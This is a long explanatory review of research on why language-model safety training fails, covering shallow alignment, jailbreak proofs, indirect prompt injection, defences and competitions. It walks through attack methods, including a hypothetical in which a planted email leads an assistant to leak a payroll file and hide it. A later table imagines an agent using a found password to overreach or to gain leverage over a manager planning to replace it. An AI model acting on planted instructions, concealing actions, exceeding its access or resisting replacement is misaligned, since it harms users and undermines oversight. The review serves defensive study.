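Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models alone would fix neither mismatched generalisation nor competing objectives, and that new abilities could create new gaps unless developers broadened safety training to match. Developers seem to have broadened it a good deal. Fixed disguises, such as encodings, now rarely work on leading Claude models, while a single persuasive rewording worked far more often on Fable 5.1. These results loosely support the idea that broader training data can fix mismatched generalisation but that competing objectives are harder to fix. The support is only loose because the 2023 and 2026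 tests used different requests and judges, and filters may explain some of the improvement.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a more mechanical explanation, which is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

The reason is visible in how a model assigns probability to a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$. If $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest, then

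$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful answer rare by changing only the probability of its first token. Suppose a model starts the harmful answer 50% of the time and, once started, completes it 90% of the time, so it gives the whole answer 45% of the time. If training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1%, the overall rate falls to 0.09%. But if anything gets the reply past that first token, the model still completes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

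Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using 330 harmful requests. Without safety training, Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma to 85.4%. The researchers then made these untrained versions begin each reply with a few words of refusal, and the most effective opening cut the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. Even a model without safety training will thus usually complete a refusal once it has begun one, so a developer can get most of the apparent benefit of safety training by teaching the model how to begin its replies.

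They then measured how far tuning had changed the model at each point in a harmful answer. At position $k$, they computed the divergence between the tuned model's next-token probabilities and the base model's, given the request and the harmful answer up to that point:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big]$$

The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. In practice, when the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned Llama model continued it harmfully for 42.1% of requests. Attackers can do this with any open model they run themselves, and at the time, Anthropic's interface for Claude also let users write the start of the model's reply.

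Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, added a reason based on the training updates. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so the model has little to learn from the later tokens. They prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. In the two Llama models they measured, the average probability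 rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, the bound is too loose to show that the gradient is small, so the theorem describes a plausible mechanism without proving that it operates in those models.

### What deeper training changed

If shallowness causes the weakness, training the later tokens should reduce it. Qi and colleagues tested this by further training the tuned Llama model on 256 examples in which a refusal follows a harmful request. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learned to stop partway through. They also included ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness, and its score on a general test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table shows attack success rates for the model without outer safeguards.

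| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for an adversarial string (two sets of requests) | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings (two sets of requests) | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The results in the first two rows are the least surprising, because those attacks closely resemble the new training examples. The other attacks also became less effective, which supports the explanation. But the automated search still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time, so shallowness was probably only part of what made the model vulnerable to it.

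In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and got similar results. Before the training, attacks that supplied the start of the answer succeeded between 68.5% and 81.5% of the time, depending on how many tokens they supplied. Afterwards, they succeeded 0.6% of the time. The success rate of the most effective of five ordinary jailbreaks fell from 23.0% to 6.6%. These figures are for the retrained model alone, without the outer safeguards in the complete SafeThinker system.

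*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another method that reaches further into the reply, preference training in stages. It suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. But Lyu and colleagues argue that reaching further into the reply is the wrong goal. In their experiments, models could turn to harmful text even after a long stretch of refusal, because a model tends to continue whatever text has just appeared. On this view, training has to teach a model to recover at any point in the reply, not just to refuse for longer.

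Safety training may give way partly because models detect harm without acting on it. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), harmful replies become easier to distinguish from harmless ones by the model's internal state as the reply gets longer. The signal is clear only at certain special tokens, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the ordinary words of the reply.

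### Training models to reason about safety

Deliberative alignment has a model reason about the safety policy before it answers, which gives it another chance to catch a harmful request. To test this against an adaptive attack, Pathmanathan and Huang trained small student models on safety reasoning written by other models, then had an attacker model revise each harmful request for up to eight rounds. The attack success rate fell from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 68% to 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B, both 2024 models without outer safeguards.

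The second result is a substantial improvement, but the difference between the two models shows how much the benefit depends on the student. It also depends on the teacher, though larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students. The researchers used the same classifier to filter the training examples and judge the answers, so the students may look somewhat safer than they are.

They also tried to exploit the finding that unsafe responses stay closer to the base model. They drew eight responses to each request and chose the one whose internal representation was least like the base model's. Across three sets of harmful requests, this reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, but it also lowered the models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge. It made almost no difference to the adaptive attack, whose success rate fell only from 68% to 66% for the Llama model and did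 not change for the Qwen model. Choosing among several responses helps little when the attacker has found a request that makes most of them unsafe.

None of this measures depth token by token. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) does so for another method of training models to reason about safety. It reports that the trained model diverges strongly from the base model throughout its responses to harmful requests, but changes little on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, and most of the change occurs during that assessment. Training can evidently go deeper than it did in the 2024 models, but divergence measures only how much a model has changed, not whether the change made it safe.

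These measurements require a model's token probabilities from before and after tuning, so outsiders cannot easily run them on the leading commercial models. *ShallowDefend* calls current safety training shallow, but it cites the 2024 measurements as evidence.

### A proof that some prompt will work

So far, each weakness has suggested a better kind of training. Wolf and colleagues argue that better training can only go so far, and their proof depends on four premises:

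- The model is a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$, so that $P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$. The weight $\alpha$ may be tiny but not zero.
- The two components remain distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from $P_-$ favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than a fixed amount $d$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two.
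- The ill-behaved component stays bad whatever the prompt. On a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), its average score never exceeds some negative number $\gamma$.
- The attacker's prompt can be as long as necessary.

The theorem then states that for any small $\epsilon$, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and that this prompt needs a length of only

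$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. The mechanism is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Given a prompt $s$, the odds of the ill-behaved component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A language model can be described as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. When a prompt is much more likely to have been produced by the ill-behaved component, the model's next sentence is more likely to come from that component too.

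For example, suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and $d = 3$, so a typical hostile sentence is about 20 times as likely under $P_-$. If every sentence provides exactly that much evidence, the weight of the ill-behaved component grows as follows:

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 6 | 98.5% |

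Testing this model with short prompts would reveal almost nothing wrong, but six sentences are enough to make it almost entirely ill-behaved. The formula also gives six sentences for $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the component were a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 2.3 more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the proof to some common defences. If the operator samples $n$ responses and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs $\log(n)/d$ more sentences, which is about 1.5 more for 100 responses in this example. Standing instructions to behave well also lengthen the prompt the attacker needs, in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, each refusal counts as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more than in a single prompt.

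### A statistical version

*Mission Impossible* (Su et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It divides a prompt into a harmful concept and a query, the wording around that concept. The attacker can change the query but has to keep the concept. The model's answer about the concept may be harmful, safe or nonsensical, and the probability of each depends on the query.

One can picture each set of probabilities as a point in a space with safe and harmful regions. An attacker can move the point a limited distance by rewording the query. The proof sets an upper limit on the volume of points from which the attacker cannot reach the harmful region, and so a lower limit on the attacker's chance of success. Unlike Wolf and colleagues' result, the proof does not rely on a mixture or an ever-longer prompt.

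The argument by Su and colleagues rests on two strong assumptions, that the model seldom answers with nonsense and that it can still give harmful answers. To support the second, they cite experiments in which researchers obtained varied harmful answers from models of the time just by changing the sampling settings. Their framework also describes preference tuning only as some change in the distribution over possible models, so it cannot represent differences between training methods in any detail.

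Su and colleagues also blame the penalty on drift, because it keeps the tuned model close to a starting model that would have answered the harmful request. They changed the penalty to keep the tuned model close to the starting model's answer to a safe version of the request instead. This reduced attack success rates, but not to zero.

### Whether real models are such mixtures

Wolf and colleagues' first premise, that a model can be written as a mixture of components, is nearly trivial by itself because it is true of any model, for example by grouping its training texts by source. Their argument depends on the components staying distinguishable and on one of them staying bad.

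Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a tuned model from 2023. They could not extract its ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behaviour as a substitute. As they gave the original model longer prompts written by the copy, its output became more like the copy's, roughly as the theory predicts, and about three sentences were enough to produce the unwanted behaviour. But they tested only a disagreeable personality and opposition to immigration, and a model may adopt an attitude from a few sentences much more readily than it discloses a confidential file.

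The way current chat models are trained also gives a reason to doubt the second premise. Developers train them on many conversations in which a hostile user gets a refusal. A model that has learned this pattern predicts refusals after hostile text, so such text is weaker evidence for the ill-behaved component. In the theorem's terms, good safety training could reduce $d$ as well as $\alpha$, and reducing $d$ does more to lengthen the prompt an attacker needs.

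The limited evidence suggests the opposite. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the estimate of $d$ was about five times larger for the tuned model than for the pretrained one. If tuning cuts $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million but raises $d$ from 0.6 to 3, the prompt that the theorem guarantees shrinks from about 18 sentences to 6. Preference tuning would then have made the behaviour much rarer in ordinary use but easier to bring out deliberately. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and it rests on one family of models from 2023.

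Premises of this kind can also be false. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) presents a separate impossibility proof for defences against prompt injection. The proof assumes that some prompts push a model's harm score above a threshold. Llama-3-8B easily met this condition, but GPT-5-Mini's score never rose above the threshold of 0.50, so the proof did not apply to that model. The test varied only how indirectly a prompt asked for unsafe content and how much it appealed to authority, so other prompts might still have pushed GPT-5-Mini's score above the threshold.

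### Prompt length and probabilities near zero

The limit on how much text real models accept does little to weaken the theorem. The required length grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so it stays short unless each sentence provides very little evidence. With $\alpha$ at one in a million and $d = 0.01$, the formula gives about 1,750 sentences, the length of a short book, which many current models can accept. An operator could get more protection by limiting input to a few sentences. In the example above, a limit of two would keep the ill-behaved component at 0.04%. Such a limit suits a form with a short text box, but not an assistant that has to read contracts.

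It is unclear whether training can make $\alpha$ small enough not to matter. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that tuning which only reweights a model's answers can never delete any of them. The exact solution for preference tuning implies the same. In the paper's experiments, the rate of harmful output fell as the filters around a model got more attempts to find a safe answer, but it levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence about tuning because the experiments tested models together with filters. They also identified harmful answers by keywords, so some of the remaining harm may be labelling errors.

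Because the attacker chooses the prompt, a tiny probability of bad behaviour is not enough. With $d = 3$, forcing attackers to write 1,000 sentences would require reducing $\alpha$ to around $10^{-1300}$, a value too small for any test to confirm. If the premises hold, making bad behaviour rarer is a very inefficient defence against a determined attacker, though it works very well against accidents.

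### From existence to an attacker's cost

Wolf and colleagues prove that a working prompt exists. They also show that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the ill-behaved component will work if the evidence from each sentence does not vary too much. But an attacker has no direct access to that component. The fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 was a good substitute because Meta had released the model's weights. Attackers on a closed model would have to build a substitute from a different model and hope that its prompts also work on the target, or search by trial and error while the provider watches for abuse. The theorem does not estimate the cost of either approach, so FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak are a much better guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

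The guarantee also covers only the next sentence the model writes, which is long enough for a rude remark but too short for a working exploit or a customer database. Wolf and colleagues note that one could extend the proof to longer passages, with different values for $\alpha$ and $d$.

The theorems show that if a harmful behaviour survives tuning as a distinct part of the model, making it rarer will not protect against every prompt. A developer who has only made a behaviour rare therefore cannot promise that no user will bring it out. Empirical evidence is needed to establish whether current commercial models meet the theorems' conditions, how many attempts an attack would take, and how likely outer safeguards would be to stop it.

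## Hostile instructions hidden in documents and web pages

Unlike a jailbreaker, who writes the whole prompt, reads the reply and tries again, someone who plants instructions in an email or web page controls only a small part of what the model reads. But this attacker doesn't need an account with the victim's employer, and the victim is an honest user of the model.

### How an email can give orders

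Planted instructions are usually for ordinary actions. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An instruction planted in a marketing message tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline. Users often ask assistants to mark emails as read, and the action is harmful here only because this user did not ask for it. A model that has learned to recognise harmful requests therefore has little in the request itself to identify it as harmful.

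The model has to work out who is asking, and it has only text to work with. The software around it joins the operator's instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and any retrieved documents $d$ into one sequence of tokens, and the model generates its reply $y$ from all of them together:

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s, u, d)$$

Special tokens mark where each part of the prompt begins, but they are input like everything else. The model has learned to give text more or less weight depending on the marker before it, and nothing guarantees that it always will. Databases once had a similar weakness that let attackers run commands by typing them into web forms. Developers fixed it by making sure the database never treats what a visitor types as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent fix inside a language model.

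A hypothetical case shows where this leads. A manager asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email.

1. The assistant calls the mail program, which returns ten messages. Their full text enters the context.
2. One message comes from a stranger. It contains a sentence, addressed to AI assistants, that gives a plausible reason for sending the payroll file to an outside address.
3. The model computes its next tokens from everything in the context. If the planted sentence carries enough weight, those tokens are a request to fetch the payroll file.
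4. The file store checks permissions. The request carries the manager's login, and she may read the payroll, so the store returns the file.
5. The model writes a second request, to email the file to the stranger, and the mail program sends it.
6. The model summarises the other nine messages for the manager and leaves out what it has done.

Every program in this chain worked as configured. The permission check that stopped a colleague from seeing the salary in the earlier example doesn't help here, because the manager is allowed to read the file. In this set-up, only the model's trained behaviour could have stopped the leak.

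### Training a ranking of instruction sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI were the first to train a model to rank instructions by their source. They placed the operator's system message above the user's messages, and both above anything that tools return, such as search results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it. If the model cannot continue without breaking a higher-ranked instruction, it should refuse.

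For planted instructions, the training target is the answer that the model would have given had it never seen them. If $d$ is a clean document and $d^{+}$ is the same document with an instruction added, the aim is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid s, u, d^{+}) = \pi_\theta(y \mid s, u, d)$$

for every reply $y$. Wallace and colleagues had a model write the planted instructions, rewarding it when it misled the target, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the results with supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the kinds of attack they had trained on, and by up to 34% on kinds they had left out. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless messages that resembled attacks. These are historical results on a model from before 2025, and the researchers wrote that it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

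A later OpenAI paper states the rule exactly. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank four sources: system, developer, user and tool. Let $A$ be the set of replies still allowed, which at first contains every possible reply. The model goes down the ranking one source at a time. If $R$ is the set of replies that satisfy the current source's instructions, the allowed set changes as follows:

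$$A \leftarrow \begin{cases} A \cap R, & A \cap R \neq \varnothing \\ A, & A \cap R = \varnothing \end{cases}$$

In words, a source can narrow the choice only if at least one allowed reply is left.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No reply satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

Taken literally, this rule would not stop the payroll email. Summarising the inbox and forwarding the file would satisfy both the manager and the stranger, so their instructions don't conflict. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that a model should ignore every instruction it finds while browsing or using a tool. That is safer, but users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a set-up guide or a colleague's list of corrections. The difficult part is learning which instructions the user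 would endorse, because a ranking doesn't identify them.

The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training teaches a model to give more influence to whatever carries a trusted label. If the surrounding software puts that label on hostile text, or an attacker forges it, the training gives the hostile text more influence. Researchers are still refining the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a five-level hierarchy with a form of DPO that accounts for the severity of each violation.

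### Preference pairs of obeying and ignoring

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) made the most direct use of preference tuning against prompt injection in *SecAlign*. They took a public dataset of instructions with good answers and added to each task's data an instruction from another task in the dataset. The preferred answer $y_w$ is the good answer to the user's instruction, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is the good answer to the planted one. Both answers already exist, so no labeller has to compare them. They then trained on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

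SecAlign also uses special markers to separate instructions from data. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a filter removes those markers from incoming data, so attackers cannot simply copy them into planted text.

StruQ, an earlier method, trained only on the good answers. Chen and colleagues argue that this does too little to prevent bad ones, because a model can produce an enormous number of different texts, and making one more likely hardly affects the others. The table shows success rates for the most effective attack on two open models from before 2025.

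| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

The models' scores on a test of general usefulness did not fall. The most effective attacks used automated search and looked nothing like the training examples, so the result seemed to show that the training generalised well.

In the column for undefended models, simple hand-written injections worked more than half the time, even though both models had already been through their developers' ordinary preference tuning. That general tuning had taught them almost nothing about whose instructions to follow, and only training aimed at prompt injection protected them against it.

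But the test counted an attack as successful only if the reply began with a particular word requested in the planted text. This is easy to score but very different from getting an agent to send a file. Meta later used an improved version of the method to build a much larger model, Meta SecAlign, and reported that attacks on agents succeeded only 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a fixed set of tests.

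### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested that defence and eleven others. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated hostile texts, scored how close each one came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

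Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences tested, which covered both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority of these defences. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Defences that only reword the prompt did no better. For two of them, the success rate on AgentDojo was as low as 1% with fixed attacks but above 95% with adaptive ones.

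Separate detectors that screen incoming text also failed. Three of the four let the adaptive attacks through more than 90% of the time, and the fourth did so 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts presented the harmful step as a routine part of the user's task, so they did not look like attacks. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate email.

These percentages measure how often a long search eventually succeeds, so they are not comparable with success rates for a single attempt. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, feedback such as a detector's confidence score, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. An attacker who sends one email to a company and never sees the reply is in a much worse position. But a developer cannot count on attackers being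 this limited, because they can practise on a copy of an open model or through an account with the same commercial model.

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from a decade of research on similar problems in image recognition. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed there as soon as attackers adapted. Models became robust only when training kept searching for new attacks against them, and only to the kinds of attack that the search covered.

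Guo, Nasr and colleagues applied this idea to the ranking of sources. During training, an attacker model wrote each hostile instruction from scratch, tested drafts on the current version of the target model, and revised them. The tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program could score the replies instead of another model. They also included harmless requests made to look forbidden, and refusing these counted as a failure.

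The target was GPT-5-Mini, and the paper describes no outer safeguards around it. After training, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 63.8% to 88.2% when human attackers adapted as they went. The same model got a perfect score on OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injection against agents. The two tests differ in content, since the human attackers were not limited to planted text, but the gap suggests that a perfect score on fixed attacks can overstate how well a model resists adaptive ones. Training also made the model's answers slightly worse, as they beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

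### Two public competitions

Two competitions on the same platform, run by the security company Gray Swan, produced the most widely quoted figures on prompt injection. One is usually summarised as an attack success rate of nearly 100%, the other as 0.5% to 8.5%. The difference does not necessarily mean that the problem almost disappeared in a year.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, across 44 scenarios. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario, which is the source of the figure of nearly 100%.

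Dziemian and colleagues report on the later competition, whose results came out in March 2026. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models. The published attack success rate for each model is successes divided by all attempts, including unskilled ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
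| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt, all models together | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Scenarios in which each model failed at least once | all of them | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Attack route | planted text or direct chat | planted text only |
| Attack had to stay hidden from the user | no | yes, in nearly all scenarios |

The two competitions gave almost the same result when counted the same way. Their headline results differ mostly because one counts scenarios in which any of many selected attacks succeeded, while the other counts individual attempts of every quality.

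The similarity doesn't show that models failed to improve either. In 2025, planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct chat, so a contest limited to planted text should have had a higher rate. But the 2026 rules were stricter. An attack generally had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply.

The published rates count only attempts in which the model took the harmful action and its reply also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the conditions on the reply, which gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the corresponding share was 23.7%, so its published 0.5% implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The rates that ignore concealment are the better guide to leaks, because a payroll file sent outside the company has leaked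 whether or not the assistant mentions it.

Other conditions favoured the attackers. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally surround the models, so the results are for the tuned models alone. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That bound seems right for an average outsider but less so for a patient expert, because a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes.

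How a developer trains a model seems to matter more for robustness than how capable the model is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a graduate-level science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the correlation between scores on that test and robustness was weak and not statistically significant. Attacks also succeeded against Meta's SecAlign model, which was one of the 13, and the open-weight models as a group, including SecAlign, were less robust than the leading closed ones.

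Some weaknesses are common to many models. One attack template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An organisation that runs agents on models from two vendors may therefore find that the same attack works on both.

### Rates by number of attempts

Developers have begun to publish how the risk grows with repeated attempts. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that the risk also varied greatly by setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

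The same model ran the email assistant that withstood about 6,000 attempts in the challenge Willison discussed. Both results can be true because the attacks and settings had little in common. Someone choosing a model for an agent that clicks through websites would have learned almost nothing from the email challenge.

Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The tests used 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan competition, with 28 new scenarios. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and rival models through their public services, which may have had safeguards of their own. The last column applies the formula for repeated attempts, assuming that every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

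| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Opus 5. Even if its rate for one attempt were really 0.15%, the chance of at least one success in fifteen independent attempts would be 2.2%. The gap probably exists because the successes cluster in a few scenarios. If they all fell in one of the 28, an average of 0.2% would mean a rate of 5.6% per attempt in that scenario and zero elsewhere. The chance of success within fifteen attempts, averaged over all the scenarios, would then be 2.1%, which is close to the measured figure. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's card doesn't include the distribution of successes. In this example, a deployment that resembled the weak scenario would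 have a more than 50% chance of a successful attack within fifteen attempts.

The large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 also appears in tests with an attacker that learns. In coding tests with extended reasoning, 7.03% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Without extended reasoning, the success rate fell from 17.44% to 0.41%. No safeguards outside the model were active, so the improvement must come from the model itself, and training is the obvious explanation. But the attacker had learned on an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it against the newest ones. If that set included Opus 4.8, the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement.

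In the same table, adding a detector for planted instructions helped Opus 5, but with Mythos 5 the number of coding scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Such small rates are noisy, and the rise is more likely due to chance, since a detector that only inspects text is very unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable.

Anthropic has since released newer models, most recently in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The figures for Opus 5 cannot be assumed to apply to them, because the jailbreak results for Fable 5.1 showed that a new release can be weaker than its predecessor against one kind of attack.

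### Why fixed tests flatter a model

Attack success rates on the 2025 competition's benchmark fell from nearly 100% to very low levels on the same attacks in little more than a year. By mid-2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting that benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The improvement is partly real progress, but scores on any fixed list of attacks also improve once developers know what kinds of attack are on it and can train against them.

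An attack's success rate also depends on which model it first worked against. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and ran them against every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Weak models yield far more successful attacks than strong ones, so a collection gathered from many models consists mostly of attacks that fail against a strong model. Only 44 attacks in the collection had originally beaten Opus 4.5, and 2.5% of the whole collection succeeded against it.

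A fixed test also counts an attack that nearly works as a failure and moves on, whereas a real attacker would change a phrase and try again. In a subset of the cases Nasr and colleagues studied, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. An automated attacker that adapts is therefore a better test than a fixed list, but it can still miss attacks that people would find.

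Low scores on fixed tests show that a model will probably resist attacks already in circulation, which an unskilled attacker would copy. They are much weaker evidence that it will resist someone who has studied a particular company's assistant and has a reason to keep trying.

### Leaks from Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have shown that attacks of this kind work on commercial products. Chen and colleagues describe one from 2024, in which the security company PromptArmor targeted Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's chat messages. The attacker needed only an ordinary account in the company's Slack and could plant a message in a public channel with no other members. When an employee asked the assistant about something in a private channel, the assistant could retrieve the planted message along with the private one. It then followed the planted instructions and produced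 a link with the confidential information encoded in it. Clicking the link sent that information outside the company.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, let an outsider extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. Copilot is an assistant that draws on an organisation's email, documents and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material, and its answer could cause the employee's software to send some of that material to the attacker. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions, partly because it read as if it were meant for a person.

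Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure and said it had affected no customers. The assistant in both products had legitimate access to everything it leaked. The attacker supplied only a piece of text, and the employee asked an ordinary question.

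## Harmful actions by models that can use tools

The Slack and Copilot attacks both depended on text from an outsider. An agent can also do harm without such text when its user asks for something harmful, when it goes too far in carrying out a legitimate task, or when it pursues its own goals. Safety training has to teach a model something different in each case.

### One password and three kinds of harm

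Suppose an agent going through a company's shared drive finds an administrator's password in an old settings file and later uses it to log in to the payroll database. This could happen in three ways.

| Kind of harm | What led to the login | What the agent should have done |
|---|---|---|
| On request | An employee asked it to use the password to look up a colleague's salary | Refused |
| Overreach | A manager asked for a staffing report, and the database rejected the agent's own account | Reported that it lacked access |
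| Own ends | The agent read that a manager planned to replace it, and looked for something to use against her | Carried on with its work or objected openly |

An agent's own ends, in this sense, are any aims that its user and operator did not give it.

The database log looks the same whether the agent caused harm on request, overreached, or acted for its own ends. The employee's request identifies the first case, but telling the other two apart requires knowing why the agent acted. The main evidence is the reasoning the model writes before it acts, which may not reflect what drove the choice.

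Preference tuning does not prevent all three kinds of harmful action equally well. A labeller can see that the request for a colleague's salary is improper. Overreach is harder to catch, because a labeller who sees only the finished staffing report will probably prefer it to a message saying that the database refused access. Training on that comparison would make the model more likely to log in without authorisation. Ordinary conversations rarely involve an agent acting for its own ends, so comparisons drawn from them include few examples of such acts.

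### Requests that a model refuses in chat

Two studies from 2024 found that models often carried out harmful requests as agents after refusing similar ones in chat. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks for browser agents and matched each with a chatbot request. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of them in chat and 74% as a browser agent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 1% and 22%. When people reworded the requests to get past refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100.

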